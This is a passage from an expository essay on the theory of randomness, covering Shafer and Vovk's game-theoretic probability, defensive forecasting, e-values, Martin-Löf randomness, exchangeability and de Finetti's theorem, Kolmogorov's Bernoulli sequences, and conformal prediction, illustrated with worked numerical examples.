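If the forecasts are too low by more than 2ε on average over the first n rounds, the right-hand side is more than 2ε²n − ε²n = ε²n, so Skeptic has more than e^(ε²n) dollars. If this happens for infinitely many n, his capital is unbounded. If he sells εK tickets each round instead of buying them, the same holds when the forecasts are too high.

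To profit from errors of any size, Skeptic divides his dollar among infinitely many accounts. He puts 25 cents into buying with ε = 1/2 and 25 cents into selling with ε = 1/2, then 12.5 cents into each with ε = 1/4, and so on. If the average error does not tend to 0, there is some δ > 0 such that it is infinitely often above δ or infinitely often below −δ. In the first case, a buying account with ε < δ/2 grows without bound, and in the second, a selling account does. The other accounts never fall below zero, so his total capital also grows without bound.

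He must also avoid losing what he has won. To do this, he can split his money once more, into parts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and follow the whole strategy with each part. He stops betting with the kth part as soon as it has grown 2ᵏ-fold. If the strategy's capital is unbounded, every part eventually reaches its target and is then worth at least a dollar, so his total tends to infinity.

Suppose 1,000 forecasts of rain average 40% and it rains on 500 of the days. The buying account with ε = 0.05 has then grown by a factor of at least e^2.5, or about 12, however the forecasts varied and whichever days were wet. After 10,000 days at the same rates, the factor is at least 72 billion.

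The proof uses no probability distribution and does not assume that the events are independent. Even if Reality chooses every outcome to ruin Skeptic, it cannot break the law without making him infinitely rich. The result covers every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, with no exceptional set of probability 0. If Forecaster must always announce the same number q, the result becomes a law for a coin that lands heads with probability q. The ordinary strong law for such a coin follows, because under the i.i.d. model Skeptic's capital is a martingale, and by Ville's inequality he becomes infinitely rich with probability 0.

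A different strategy covers a game of N rounds. Let Sₙ = d₁ + … + dₙ, and let Skeptic buy 2Sₙ₋₁/N tickets in round n. Some algebra shows that his capital is always

Kₙ = [Sₙ² + N − (d₁² + … + dₙ²)] / N.

His capital is never negative, and at the end it is at least S_N²/N. If the average error is at least δ in either direction, he therefore finishes with at least Nδ² dollars. With 10,000 forecasts and δ = 0.05, that is $25, so an average error of at least five percentage points has an upper probability of at most 1/25.

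### When Skeptic's winnings count as evidence

So far these are theorems about money. Shafer and Vovk connect them to the world by adding a non-mathematical hypothesis, that no strategy certain to avoid bankruptcy has a reasonable chance of making Skeptic rich. If we accept this for a particular series of forecasts, an event with upper probability 0.001 is unlikely, because Skeptic could multiply his money by a thousand if it happened. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, traces the game-theoretic books back to Kolmogorov's principle that an event of very small probability will not happen on a single trial. A single probability of 0.4 acquires this kind of meaning only as part of a long series, through the law of large numbers.

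Algorithmic randomness and game-theoretic probability both descend from Ville's martingales. An algorithmic definition of randomness must limit which gamblers count, but Shafer and Vovk need no such limit because they consider what Skeptic can guarantee before he sees the outcomes. A gambler who bets everything on each digit of the quarter's string shows only that the string had an upper probability of 2⁻²⁰, as every string of twenty tosses does. The strategies in Shafer and Vovk's proofs are computable, but their definitions do not require this.

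Game-theoretic probability never classifies a sequence as random and, unlike complexity, does not favor simple strategies over contrived ones. Its advantage is that every statement about a finite game has definite numbers, without the unspecified constants of the algorithmic theory.

### Agreement with ordinary probability theory

Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, compares the game with ordinary probability theory when every outcome is 0 or 1. Let E be any set of possible records of forecasts and outcomes that ordinary probability theory can handle. Each rule that derives the next forecast from the earlier outcomes gives E a probability, calculated on the assumption that the outcomes follow the forecasts. Vovk proved that the least upper bound of these probabilities equals the upper probability of E in the betting game. If Skeptic can turn *a* dollars into at least $1 whenever E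 happens, then by Ville's inequality E has probability at most *a* under every such rule, so the bound is no greater than the upper probability. The harder half of the proof shows that Skeptic needs no more starting money than the bound.

Frongillo explains the agreement with a game in which a gambler chooses a strategy and World chooses a probability distribution. If World moves first, the value of the game is the largest probability that any distribution consistent with the prices gives to the event. If the gambler moves first, it is the upper probability. The two are equal when neither player gains by moving second. In the example of the share that may stay at $8, any distribution that makes tomorrow's expected price $8 gives a rise a probability of at most 0.6, which equals the cost of the bet. Frongillo proves a general theorem of this kind for games with a fixed number of rounds and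 conjectures that it extends to endless games.

Even where the probabilities agree, the betting strategies contain more information than the probabilities. For example, the event that frequencies fail to converge and the event that they violate the law of the iterated logarithm both have probability 0, but Skeptic has to bet differently to profit from each.

### Judging a forecaster

In the 1980s the British statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only on the forecasts she made and the outcomes that followed. He called this the prequential principle. It excludes the method behind the forecasts and what she would have forecast if events had gone differently. Skeptic's bets in the forecasting game satisfy the principle because they depend only on forecasts and outcomes.

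Shafer and Vovk use the example of a weather forecaster. A statistician would ordinarily test her by treating her forecasts as conditional probabilities from one distribution, fixed at the outset, over all possible sequences of weather, but she has no such distribution. She relies on maps, experience and computer programs that are always changing, and she has never worked out what she would have forecast for Tuesday if Monday had been dry instead of wet.

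Any strategy for Skeptic can be used to test a forecaster's predictions. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, every law of probability provides a way of testing forecasts, and vice versa. The law of large numbers gives a weak test. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster announces 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one. Her average error is 0, so she passes, although she is always wrong.

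Calibration is a stricter requirement. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was close to 30%, and likewise for every other value. Skeptic can test this by staking a small fraction of his capital on rain, as before, but only when the forecast is close to 30%. He then gets rich if it rains too often on those days. He can also divide his money among bets that it rains too often or too rarely at many different forecast values.

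### Forecasts that Skeptic cannot beat

Forecaster can also use Skeptic's strategies. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, change the order of play, so that before each forecast Skeptic must reveal how many tickets S(p) he would buy at every possible price p. They require S to be a continuous function, so a tiny change in the price may change his bet only slightly. Forecaster can then prevent him from ever making money:

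- If S(p) is 0 for some price p, Forecaster announces that price, and Skeptic does not bet.
- If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays $1 for tickets that can never pay more than $1.
- If S is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic gives tickets away.

A continuous function that is never 0 cannot change sign, so there are no other cases. Now let Skeptic follow a continuous strategy that would make him rich if the forecasts were badly calibrated. Forecaster stops him from getting rich, so the forecasts are calibrated whatever Reality does.

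Forecasts produced this way are only as good as the test. The strategy for N rounds, in which Skeptic buys 2Sₙ₋₁/N tickets, tests only the average error. Forecaster defeats it by announcing 1 whenever the past outcomes add up to more than the past forecasts, and 0 otherwise. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that this amounts to predicting with certainty that tomorrow will be like today. After T days the average error is at most 1/T, which is close to the best possible, but the method would still make a poor weather forecast.

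A test of calibration gives more sensible results. Vovk and colleagues combine strategies that bet near every possible price and simplify the result to

S(p) = the sum over past rounds i of exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²) · (yᵢ − pᵢ).

For a candidate forecast p, S(p) adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving most weight to forecasts close to p. It is positive if those forecasts were too low and negative if they were too high. The algorithm looks for a p where S(p) is zero. With σ = 0.01 on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, it gave almost the same forecasts as Laplace's rule, which follows the running frequency. The sequence then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began and rose again once the ones began, pausing near 0.5 on the way.

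Perdomo and Recht prove that defensive forecasts can pass for the true probabilities. For a large class of functions of forecast and outcome, the average over T actual outcomes is within a constant divided by √T of the average expected if each outcome had been a coin toss with the forecast probability. This holds even if an adversary chose the outcomes after seeing the forecasts. They stress that the method corrects past errors and does not look into the future. No such theorem supports the separate assumption that the future will resemble the past.

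Dawid had already described an adversary who seems to make calibration impossible. The adversary makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and never otherwise, so no method can be calibrated. Vovk and colleagues reply that their forecasts would approach 0.5 against this adversary. Finding fault with them would then require treating forecasts just below 0.5 differently from those just above it. A continuous strategy cannot do this, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than exact calibration, which forecasters can achieve by randomising a little.

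Calibration is not enough for a good forecast. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the clouds. Vovk and colleagues address this by letting Skeptic's bets depend on the other data available before each forecast, so Forecaster has to use those data too.

### Tests that may stop at any time

Many scientists look at their data while collecting them and stop when the result is significant. With ordinary p-values, this can greatly increase the chance of a false positive. If someone tests a fair coin for bias after every toss at the 5% level, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that she will eventually reject fairness with probability 1. A test based on Skeptic's capital does not have this problem. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is correct, the probability that his capital ever grows from $1 to $20 is at most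 1/20, so she can check after every toss and stop when she likes. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

For example, a supplier promises that at most 2% of its parts are defective. An inspector starts with $1 and examines the parts one by one, betting on each with $0.02 tickets that pay $1 if the part is defective. She always buys about 1.53 tickets for every dollar she has, a bet suited to a true defect rate of about 5%. Each defective part then multiplies her capital by about 2.5, and each good one by 0.969. If seven of the first 100 parts are defective, she has about $34, which is enough to reject the supplier's promise at the 5% level.

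Her test requires only that the probability of a defect in the next part is at most 2%, whatever has happened so far, so the parts don't have to be independent. If the probability is lower, her bet is unfavourable and her capital tends to shrink. She may buy tickets but not sell them, because if the rate were below 2%, selling would tend to make her a profit even though the promise had been kept.

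The same principle applies to whole experiments. Ramdas and Wang describe a scientist whose promising but inconclusive result prompts a second scientist to run a follow-up. If the first gets an e-value of 4 and the second an e-value of 6, the combined e-value is their product, 24. Multiplying is valid because, if the hypothesis is true, the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the first result was. P-values from such studies are hard to combine, because the second study might not exist if the first had come out differently.

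The usual objection to e-values is that they are less likely than p-values to detect a real effect. Ramdas and Wang reply that any test at the 5% level can be written as an e-value that is 20 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so nothing is lost in principle. But when e-values are multiplied to combine evidence, a single 0 makes the product 0, however strong the other evidence is. They therefore prefer e-values with the largest expected logarithm under the alternative hypothesis, which makes the evidence grow fastest in the long run but lowers the chance of reaching a fixed threshold. They accept that p-values may be better when an experiment's design is rigid.

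### Where do the prices come from?

Shafer and Vovk's theory takes Forecaster's prices as given. Its theorems hold wherever the prices come from, but what the theorems mean in practice depends on the source. In quantum mechanics, the prices come from physical theory. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, traders set them by buying and selling contracts on elections. Ignoring transaction costs, if that market quoted a price for a Democratic victory before every American presidential election forever, either the average price would approach the frequency of Democratic victories or a trader could become infinitely rich while risking one dollar. Someone may also announce prices that only express which bets she would accept. Shafer and Vovk then drop the hypothesis that Skeptic will not get rich, so no outcome can refute her.

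Betting alone therefore does not produce probabilities. It lets us derive the consequences of quoted prices and test those prices. This limitation is a weak objection to the theory as a rival to Kolmogorov's, since his axioms also start from probabilities that somebody else must supply.

A related objection is that the hypothesis about Skeptic explains probability by probability, because it includes the phrase "reasonable chance" of getting rich. Shafer and Vovk concede that the phrase is undefined. But Kolmogorov needed the equally undefined "practically certain" at the same point, so any attempt to connect probabilities with single events seems to face this difficulty.

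Shafer and Vovk also claim that they assume less than ordinary probability theory. If each outcome can be any number in an interval, they need only a price for that number, whereas a probability distribution fixes a price for every function of it. Frongillo doesn't think this is a fair criticism. The classical law of large numbers for bounded quantities, for example, needs only that each has an expected value of 0 given the earlier ones, so it holds for a whole set of distributions without anyone having to choose one. He thinks a better criticism is that classical theorems don't state which distributions they cover, which can be difficult to work out.

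Frongillo thinks a stronger argument for the game-theoretic approach comes from data that no random process produced. He recalls Kolmogorov's complaint about using probability to analyse literature. Results about betting still apply to such data, because they hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

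## How do these definitions relate to i.i.d. data?

Martin-Löf randomness is a property of an individual sequence, whereas the i.i.d. model describes the source that produces the sequence. With probability 1, an i.i.d. source produces a sequence that is Martin-Löf random relative to the source's distribution.

The proof resembles Wald's argument for collectives. The source's output fails any one test with probability 0, and there are only countably many tests, so it passes all of them with probability 1. Tadaki notes that this holds even if the source is a loaded die and no algorithm can calculate the probabilities of its faces.

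The theorem lets us replace statements about almost all sequences with statements about particular ones. By the strong law of large numbers, a die with probability q of a six shows sixes with limiting frequency q, except on an unspecified set of sequences that has probability 0. Tadaki proves that the frequency converges to q in every sequence that is Martin-Löf random relative to the die. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, one can strengthen every theorem of probability theory by replacing "with probability one" with "for all Martin-Löf random sequences". This is slightly too broad, because the replacement works only for laws whose violation an algorithm can detect. For example, a fair coin produces a sequence different from the digits of Ω with probability one, but those digits are Martin-Löf random.

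Martin-Löf randomness also excludes some sequences with the right frequencies. If a source produces *a* with probability 1 and *b* with probability 0, the sequence *abaaaa…* satisfies the law of large numbers and is even a collective. Tadaki shows that it is not Martin-Löf random relative to the source, because a sequence that is random in this sense never contains a value with probability 0.

### Why a random sequence does not reveal its source

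The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a sequence can be Martin-Löf random relative to a fair coin without having come from one. The binary digits of Ω, for example, are random in this sense but are fixed by a mathematical definition.

*Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026) applies Martin-Löf randomness to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. When a magnet separates particles by their spin, each one goes up or down depending on whether it started in the upper or lower half of its wave packet. The standard theory adds a postulate that the starting positions are typical of the quantum probabilities, but it is unclear what "typical" means if nothing drew them at random. Barrett and colleagues propose a law that the initial configuration of all the particles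 is Martin-Löf random relative to those probabilities. They prove that the results of any series of measurements an algorithm can specify are then Martin-Löf random too. In their basic example, the limiting frequency of "up" is certain to be 1/2, and no step in the theory involves chance.

They have to restrict the series of measurements because someone who knew all the positions could turn each magnet so that its particle went up. Kamke's objection to collectives relied on the same kind of foreknowledge.

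A source that involves chance but is not i.i.d. can also produce sequences typical of a fair coin. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(4n) on the nth toss, which is 75% on the first toss, 62.5% on the second and about 58.3% on the third. The tosses are independent but not identically distributed, yet with probability 1 they form a sequence that is Martin-Löf random relative to a fair coin.

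The reason is a criterion due to Kakutani. *How powerful are integer-valued martingales?* (2010) describes a version that Vovk proved for Martin-Löf random sequences. The changing coin and the fair coin have the same random sequences if the squares of the biases have a finite sum, and none in common if the sum is infinite. Here the squares add up to about 0.1. Even a gambler who knew every bias and bet accordingly at even odds would multiply her money by only about 1.24 (as a geometric mean) over the infinite game. If the bias were 1/(4√n) instead, the sum would be infinite and her money would grow without limit.

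### Typical of which model?

A sequence is called typical of a model if it is Martin-Löf random relative to that model. Vovk prefers "typical" to "random" because "random" so often means i.i.d., and he mentions that Kolmogorov approved the Russian equivalent of "typical".

The definitions also apply to models that are not i.i.d. Consider a source whose first bit is a fair toss and whose every later bit repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. This is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next value depend only on the present value. The sequence it produces is typical of the chain, so at odds that match the chain's probabilities, no gambler whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below will get infinitely rich. The sequence is not typical of a fair coin, even though half of its bits are ones in the long run, because a gambler who stakes 80% of her money on a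 repetition each time, at even odds, doubles her money about every two bits. It is not typical of any other coin either, because ones make up half of all the bits but 90% of the bits that follow a one.

We can also make typical sequences of dependent sources out of coin tosses. Suppose we write 1 for each pair of neighbouring tosses that includes at least one head, and 0 otherwise. A quarter of the results are zeros, but half of the results that follow a zero are zeros, so the results are dependent. The conservation of randomness, a theorem in *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Irreversibility* (2019), implies that if the tosses are typical of a fair coin, the results are typical of the source we get by applying this rule to a fair coin.

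Algorithmic randomness means that a sequence is typical of a model, which may or may not make the observations independent. Independence is a property of the model, so algorithmic randomness is not an alternative to it.

A sequence can easily be typical of some model. In an example from *Identification of Probabilities* (2017), a source picks one of k letters at random and repeats it forever, and the sequence *aaaa…* is typical of this source for every k. *Probability Measures and Effective Randomness* (Reimann and Slaman, 2007) proves that every sequence that no algorithm can compute is random for some distribution that gives that sequence probability zero. Calling a sequence random therefore means little unless we know the model and the model is reasonably simple.

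Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, suggests that simple models are usually available. His models are finite sets, and an object is typical of a set if its complexity, given the set, is close to the logarithm of the set's size. He weights each object by roughly the probability that a computer prints it when its program comes from coin tosses. Some objects with complexity above *a* are not typical of any set less than half as complex as they are, and their total weight is about 2^(−a/2). The weight of all objects with complexity above *a* shrinks far more slowly as *a* grows. By this weighting, almost all complex objects therefore have a model less than half as complex as they are. Vovk also considers extending this to whatever physical processes produce, but he calls that interpretation very speculative.

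| Definition | What may be random | Relative to what | Finite or infinite | Usable in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. model | A source | One distribution, often unknown, for all observations | Either | Yes, as an assumption about where data come from |
| Collective | A sequence | A limiting frequency and a family of selection rules | Infinite | One can try out rules, but finite data never settle a limit |
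| Kolmogorov's finite tables | A table of digits | A finite set of rules, a minimum length and a tolerance | Finite | Yes, if the set of rules is small |
| Martin-Löf randomness | A sequence | A model and all effective tests | Infinite | An algorithm can reject a sequence but never confirm one |
| Computable and Schnorr randomness | A sequence | A model and gamblers who can compute their stakes | Infinite | Anyone can play a given strategy, but no single strategy is enough |
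| Kolmogorov complexity | A string, by degrees | A model and a programming language | Finite | Only approximately, but real compressors give valid tests |
| Game-theoretic probability | Nothing; the theory tests prices | Prices quoted before each outcome | Either | Yes, with definite numbers |

### De Finetti's theorem

People who assume i.i.d. data seldom know the distribution and assume only that there is one. This weaker hypothesis is closely related to exchangeability. A distribution over sequences is exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. (For infinite sequences, reorderings move only finitely many terms.) Every i.i.d. distribution is exchangeable, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors.

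Exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it forever. The probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. If the first toss is heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, so the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.82. The tosses are therefore dependent, but they are exchangeable because reordering a sequence of results doesn't change its probability.

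The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences has this form. For zeros and ones, there is always a distribution over coins such that, for every string with k ones among n terms,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the average of qᵏ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the coins,

where q is a coin's probability of a one. For other kinds of data, the coins become i.i.d. distributions over the possible observations. Hewitt and Savage extended the theorem to practically every kind of data that matters in applied science.

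Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (where "randomness" means i.i.d.), explains what this means for testing. A test at the 5% level is a set A of sequences, chosen in advance, that has probability at most 5% under every distribution in the hypothesis. If A has probability at most 5% under every i.i.d. distribution, the same is true under every exchangeable distribution, because an exchangeable distribution gives A an average of the i.i.d. probabilities. So every test of the i.i.d. hypothesis is also a test of exchangeability at the same level, and the reverse is true because i.i.d. distributions are exchangeable. The same argument works for p-values and e-values.

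Therefore, nobody can use an infinite sequence to reject the i.i.d. hypothesis without also rejecting exchangeability. The person with the bag has a source that is not i.i.d., but the sequence shows only the tosses of one coin. Vovk concludes that the two assumptions are the same in this setting, though he reports that not everyone finds it intuitive to identify a set of models with the averages of those models. They have a point about sources, since the bag is part of the mechanism and repeating the whole experiment would reveal it, but a single sequence contains no evidence of the bag.

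### Seven different numbers

De Finetti's theorem fails for sequences of a fixed finite length. If we draw both balls from a hat that contains one black ball and one white ball, the sequence of colours is exchangeable and the two colours always differ. Two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q differ with probability 2q(1−q), which is at most 1/2. Averaging over coins cannot raise this above 1/2, so no mixture of coins can reproduce the draws from the hat.

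Vovk generalises the example to N observations that are all different and all lie between 1 and N. For instance, let the observations be the finishing positions of seven runners, listed by the numbers on their shirts. If the runners are equally good, every order is equally likely, so the list is exchangeable. It contains each number from 1 to 7 once, with certainty. Under the i.i.d. hypothesis, the seven numbers would be separate draws from one distribution, with probabilities q₁, …, q₇ for the possible values. The probability that each value comes up once is then 7! · q₁ · q₂ · … · q₇. This is largest when all the values are equally likely, so it is at most

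7!/7⁷ = 5,040/823,543 ≈ 0.6%.

An event involving N observations can be certain under one exchangeable distribution but have probability at most N!/Nᴺ under every i.i.d. distribution. Observing such an event can therefore be highly significant evidence against the i.i.d. hypothesis. The bound is approximately √(2πN) · e⁻ᴺ, and for N = 18 it is below the "five sigma" level, about one in three million, that particle physicists require for a discovery. Vovk shows that the gap cannot be wider, because an event with probability at most ε under every i.i.d. distribution has probability at most ε · Nᴺ/N! under any exchangeable one.

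The evidence against the i.i.d. hypothesis is that the values are exactly 1 to 7, which someone must have specified beforehand. Seven heights measured to the nearest micrometre will almost certainly all differ too, but this is not evidence against the hypothesis, because i.i.d. heights would be very unlikely to repeat.

Anyone can also make a list exchangeable by shuffling it, as Vovk points out, but shuffling cannot make it i.i.d. A thousand cards, half marked 0 and half marked 1, are exchangeable after a good shuffle. The probability of exactly 500 ones is then 100%, while a coin tossed a thousand times gives exactly 500 heads with probability at most 2.52%, whatever its bias. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 40, which is much smaller than the factor for lists whose numbers are all different. For zeros and ones, the factor grows only like √N, where N is the length of the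 list, and for K possible values it grows like N^((K−1)/2).

The gap also closes if the list is a small part of a longer exchangeable one. For example, if a hat holds a million tickets numbered 1 to 7 in equal proportions, seven tickets drawn from it are practically i.i.d., because removing a few tickets hardly changes the proportions. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved more generally that the distribution of the first r terms of an exchangeable sequence of length k is almost an average of i.i.d. distributions, with an error that shrinks like 1/k.

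### Bernoulli sequences

In 1963, Kolmogorov defined randomness for finite tables. He later used complexity to give a second definition for finite data, which does not require a probability to be specified in advance. He called the sequences that meet this definition Bernoulli sequences, after the independent trials with a constant probability that Jacob Bernoulli studied. The details first appeared in Martin-Löf's 1966 paper, and Kolmogorov published his own account in 1968.

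Let x be a string of length n with k ones, and let S be the number of strings with the same n and k. With log₂ S bits one can specify any of them. Kolmogorov calls x a Bernoulli sequence if the difference

log₂ S − C(x | n, k)

is small, where C(x | n, k) is the complexity of x given n and k. For example, 1,000 tosses with 600 ones form a Bernoulli sequence if their complexity is close to 966 bits, although they are far from typical of a fair coin.

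Martin-Löf's version uses tests that, at level m, reject at most a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of the strings in each group with the same n and k.

Kolmogorov informally described Bernoulli sequences as the results of independent trials, but according to Vovk, who was his student in the 1980s, the formal definition describes exchangeability instead. A distribution over strings of length n is exchangeable exactly when all strings with the same number of ones have the same probability. A test that obeys Martin-Löf's condition therefore rejects with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ under every exchangeable distribution, so it is a test of exchangeability. It compares a string only with its own reorderings, so it never rejects a string because of its number of ones. For example, a well-shuffled row of 500 zeros and 500 ones counts as a Bernoulli sequence.

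Kolmogorov had written that his definition captured independent trials "approximately". Vovk assumed that this referred to the small difference between i.i.d. and exchangeable strings of zeros and ones. When he asked, Kolmogorov told him that it did not, and did not explain further.

For infinite sequences, the difference disappears here too. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) proves that tests of Martin-Löf's kind and tests valid for every coin reject the same infinite sequences. The main step compares drawing balls from an urn with and without replacement. If the urn contains n² balls, any result of n draws is at most a constant factor more probable without replacement than with it. For 100 draws from 10,000 balls, this factor is below 2.74. The paper also shows that a sequence passes all these tests exactly when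 it is Martin-Löf random relative to some coin, provided that the tests for that coin can look up its probability of heads. There is only one such coin, because its probability of heads must equal the limiting frequency of ones in the sequence.

### The order and the bag

In a note from 1986, which he later translated with proofs as *On the concept of Bernoulliness*, Vovk (2016) defined Bernoulli sequences by tests valid for every coin and calculated how far his definition is from Kolmogorov's. He later stated the result for data of any kind. The bag of a sequence is the collection of its values with their repetitions but without their order. The theorem is

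D(sequence) = D(bag) + D(order),

up to an additive constant. D(sequence) is the randomness deficiency relative to the i.i.d. hypothesis with an unknown distribution, and D(bag) is the smallest such deficiency among all reorderings of the sequence. D(order) is the deficiency relative to exchangeability, calculated by tests that may use the value of D(bag). Finite data thus look i.i.d. if and only if their order looks like the result of a shuffle and their bag is one that an i.i.d. source could plausibly produce.

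The theorem holds because every i.i.d. source works as if it first drew a bag and then shuffled it. *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness* (2019) gives a version for e-values that has no unspecified constants. Let E be any e-value against the i.i.d. hypothesis, and let F be the average of E over all reorderings of the data. F depends only on the bag and has the same expected value as E under every i.i.d. distribution, so it is also an e-value against the i.i.d. hypothesis. The ratio E/F averages 1 over the reorderings of any bag (as long as F is not 0), so it is an e-value against exchangeability. Every bet against the i.i.d. hypothesis is therefore a bet on the bag multiplied by a bet on the order, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

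The table splits the payoffs of three bets, each chosen before seeing the data. The payoffs are the largest possible for a bet that is fair or unfavourable under every i.i.d. distribution.

| A bet that the data will be | Factor for the bag | Factor for the order | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… (20 alternating terms) | 5.7 | 184,756 | 1,048,576 |
| The numbers 1 to 7 in any order | 163 | 1 | 163 |
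| The numbers 1 to 7 in ascending order | 163 | 5,040 | 823,543 |

The alternating sequence has a bad order, because it is one of 184,756 ways to arrange ten zeros and ten ones, and someone picked it in advance. Its bag (the values without their order) is also slightly suspicious, because a fair coin gives exactly ten ones in 20 tosses less than a fifth of the time. The seven different numbers have a bad bag, whatever their order.

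The contrast is greater in longer sequences. For 1,000 alternating terms, D(order) is about 995 bits and D(bag) about 5, ignoring the constants. For a shuffled list of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, D(order) is about 0 and D(bag) about 1,436.

The balanced bag gets its five bits because the number 500 is easy to describe. Vovk shows that, for zeros and ones, D(bag) measures how easy it is to single out the number of ones among its neighbours, in a range about as wide as the standard deviation. For 1,000 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the standard deviation is about 16. The phrase "half of the tosses" singles out 500, but 503 has no comparably short description, so 503 heads would not be suspicious. For binary strings, D(bag) never exceeds about ½ log₂ N, and specialists in algorithmic randomness usually ignore terms of that size. Kolmogorov guessed that the unspecified constants in natural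 versions of the theory would run to hundreds of bits, which would hide five bits.

A statistician would not ignore five bits, since they correspond to a factor of 32 in a p-value. If there are at least as many possible values as observations, D(bag) can reach about 1.44 bits per observation, which in a long enough sequence exceeds even large constants. Shuffling the data destroys any evidence in their order but leaves D(bag) unchanged.

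## Can real data be tested for being i.i.d.?

No algorithm can compute a dataset's randomness deficiency relative to the i.i.d. hypothesis, although this would be the obvious way to check whether the data look i.i.d. An algorithm can only approximate the deficiency from below, so if the approximation has reached 3 bits after a year of computing, the true value could still be 300 bits.

The unspecified constant is an even bigger problem. Vovk points out that a constant of only 100 bits becomes a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in a p-value. If we test 100 tosses against a fair coin, the deficiency is at most about 100 bits, so with an uncertainty of that size even 100 heads in a row would not be significant.

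### Theorems without constants

Vovk's solution is to give up the single best test and prove theorems about whole classes of p-values and e-values, since each particular one has definite numerical values. A typical theorem states that for every test of one kind there is a test of another kind that is weaker by a factor of at most, say, three. He calls this the functional theory of randomness. It includes the result that every bet against the i.i.d. hypothesis is a bet on the bag multiplied by a bet on the order.

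The drawback is that a dataset no longer has a single deficiency. A researcher must choose a test before seeing the data, and the result depends on that choice. Vovk still uses the algorithmic theory as a guide. He first reasons from the false assumption that each class of tests contains a strongest one, then looks for a true statement about classes that captures the same idea.

### Conformal prediction

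Vovk had studied Bernoulli sequences under Kolmogorov and thought the i.i.d. assumption too narrow to take seriously. In 1996 he joined Alex Gammerman's machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London. Vladimir Vapnik, who was working there on support vector machines, often assumed i.i.d. data without saying so. Vovk began to ask how one should predict if the assumption were true, and this led to conformal prediction.

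Ideally, he would predict the label of a new object by attaching each possible label to it in turn, adding the result to the training data, and computing the deficiency of the whole sequence. Labels that make the deficiency large are implausible. Because the deficiency is uncomputable, the practical method replaces it with an ordinary test. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) gives the general method, which keeps every label for which the test does not reject the extended data.

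The usual test needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how strange an example looks among the others. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this concept came from randomness deficiency. Almost any machine-learning algorithm can supply a score, as long as reordering the examples does not change their scores. The score in Vovk's *Testing randomness* (2020) is the distance from an example to the nearest other example with the same label, divided by the distance to the nearest example with a different label.

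Suppose we have measured nine birds' eggs from two species, A and B, and want to know the species of a tenth egg, which is 22 mm long. We calculate all ten scores twice, once with the new egg labelled A and once with it labelled B.

| Length of egg | Species | Score if the new egg is A | Score if the new egg is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | A | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 21 mm | A | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 23 mm | A | 0.33 | 1.00 |
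| 24 mm | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 27 mm | A | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 26 mm | B | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 29 mm | B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 31 mm | B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 34 mm | B | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 22 mm | new | 0.25 | 4.00 |

The p-value of a label is the fraction of the ten scores that are at least as large as the new egg's. For A, eight of the ten scores are at least 0.25, so the p-value is 0.8. For B, the new egg has the largest score, so the p-value is 0.1. If we accept an error rate of 10%, we keep the labels with p-values above 0.1 and predict the set {A}. For an egg of 25 mm, the p-values would be 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the set would contain both species.

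The guarantee comes from exchangeability. If the ten eggs are exchangeable, the new egg's score, computed with its true label, is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore ranks above all the others with probability at most 1/10, so the predicted set misses the true species at most 10% of the time. This holds for any scoring rule, but a poor one makes the sets too large to be useful. The 10% is an average over all training sets and new eggs, so the error rate for one species may be higher.

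With n training examples, no conformal p-value can be below 1/(n+1). With nine training eggs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the test can never rule out a species at the 5% level. Ruling one out at the 1% level requires at least 99 training examples.

### What does exchangeability cost?

A method that uses the full i.i.d. assumption can appear to do much better than conformal prediction, which uses only exchangeability. Suppose six observations are six different numbers from 1 to 7. An i.i.d. predictor can rule out the missing number as the seventh observation at a level of 0.6%, because seven i.i.d. draws almost never include each number once. Vovk notes that this test gives no information under exchangeability. If the numbers are the finishing positions of seven runners, the seventh is always the missing number, so the i.i.d. predictor is always wrong.

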